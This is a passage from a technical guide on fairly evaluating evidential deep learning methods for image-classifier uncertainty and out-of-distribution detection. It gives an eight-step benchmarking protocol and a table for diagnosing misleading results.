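Tests of a remedy need simple baselines, because evidential methods do not always beat them. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using the same ResNet-50 design and three runs for each. Standard EDL and PostNet were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at abstaining on inputs they were likely to misclassify. On far-OOD images, a deep ensemble clearly beat the single network, and the two evidential methods were again among the worst.

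The following protocol includes the main controls:

1. **Decide on the use first.** Write down the measure, the number of classes and any fixed cut-off before looking at test results.
2. **Keep the final OOD data out of tuning.** If tuning needs OOD images, use different kinds from those in the final test. Kopetzki and colleagues, for example, chose the cut-offs for their certified results to maximise accuracy at separating familiar from unfamiliar validation images. A cut-off chosen this way may not suit other OOD data.
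3. **Use the same backbone for every method.** Keep the data augmentation and training length the same, and give each method an equal number of tuning runs.
4. **Include two baselines.** Train a softmax network and score it by its largest logit or its energy, and train an ensemble of about five such networks.
5. **Test the parts separately.** For a new layer and a new penalty, train all four combinations and tune each one. Otherwise a poorly trained baseline can exaggerate the gain, as may have happened in VI-EDL's ablation.
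6. **Repeat with at least five seeds.** On attacked clothing images, Barker and colleagues report acceptance rates of 52.2% ± 9.5 for standard EDL and 47.6% ± 8.8 for I-EDL over ten runs. If these spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 4.1 and could easily be chance.
7. **Report accuracy on all ID inputs, and separately on accepted ones.** Refusing harder images raises accuracy on the rest. In the C-EDL results for flowers, accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.6% while the share of familiar images accepted fell from 64% to 48%.
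8. **Report both shares accepted.** Give the ID and OOD figures at the fixed cut-off, then again with every method set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Add the old classifier with rescaled evidence as one more baseline.

### Diagnosing a disappointing or suspicious result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer OOD inputs pass a fixed cut-off, but AUROC is unchanged | Evidence is smaller for every input | Rescale the old classifier's evidence to the same median ID vacuity |
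| Vacuity is near 0 for ID and OOD inputs | The loss or a high target lets evidence grow | Check the slope of the loss, then train for twice as long |
| Vacuity is near 1 for ID and OOD inputs | The penalty is too strong, or training started with almost no gradient | Track accuracy and the share of training images with vacuity above 0.99 |
| AUROC is well below 50% | The score has the wrong sign, or OOD features are larger | Check the sign, then rescale features to a common norm |
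| Far-OOD results are good but near-OOD results are poor | Similar objects get similar features | Compare cosines and try features from earlier layers |
| AUROC is much higher on a set with more answer options | K differs between ID and OOD inputs | Score both with the same K |
| Detection improves as an attack gets larger | The search is failing | Add steps and restarts, or target the logits or cosines |
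| ID vacuity does not fall with more training data | The penalty sets the amount of evidence | Compare the spread with that of retrained networks |
| A softmax network with the same backbone does equally well | The gain comes from the backbone or training settings | Repeat the ablation with equal tuning |
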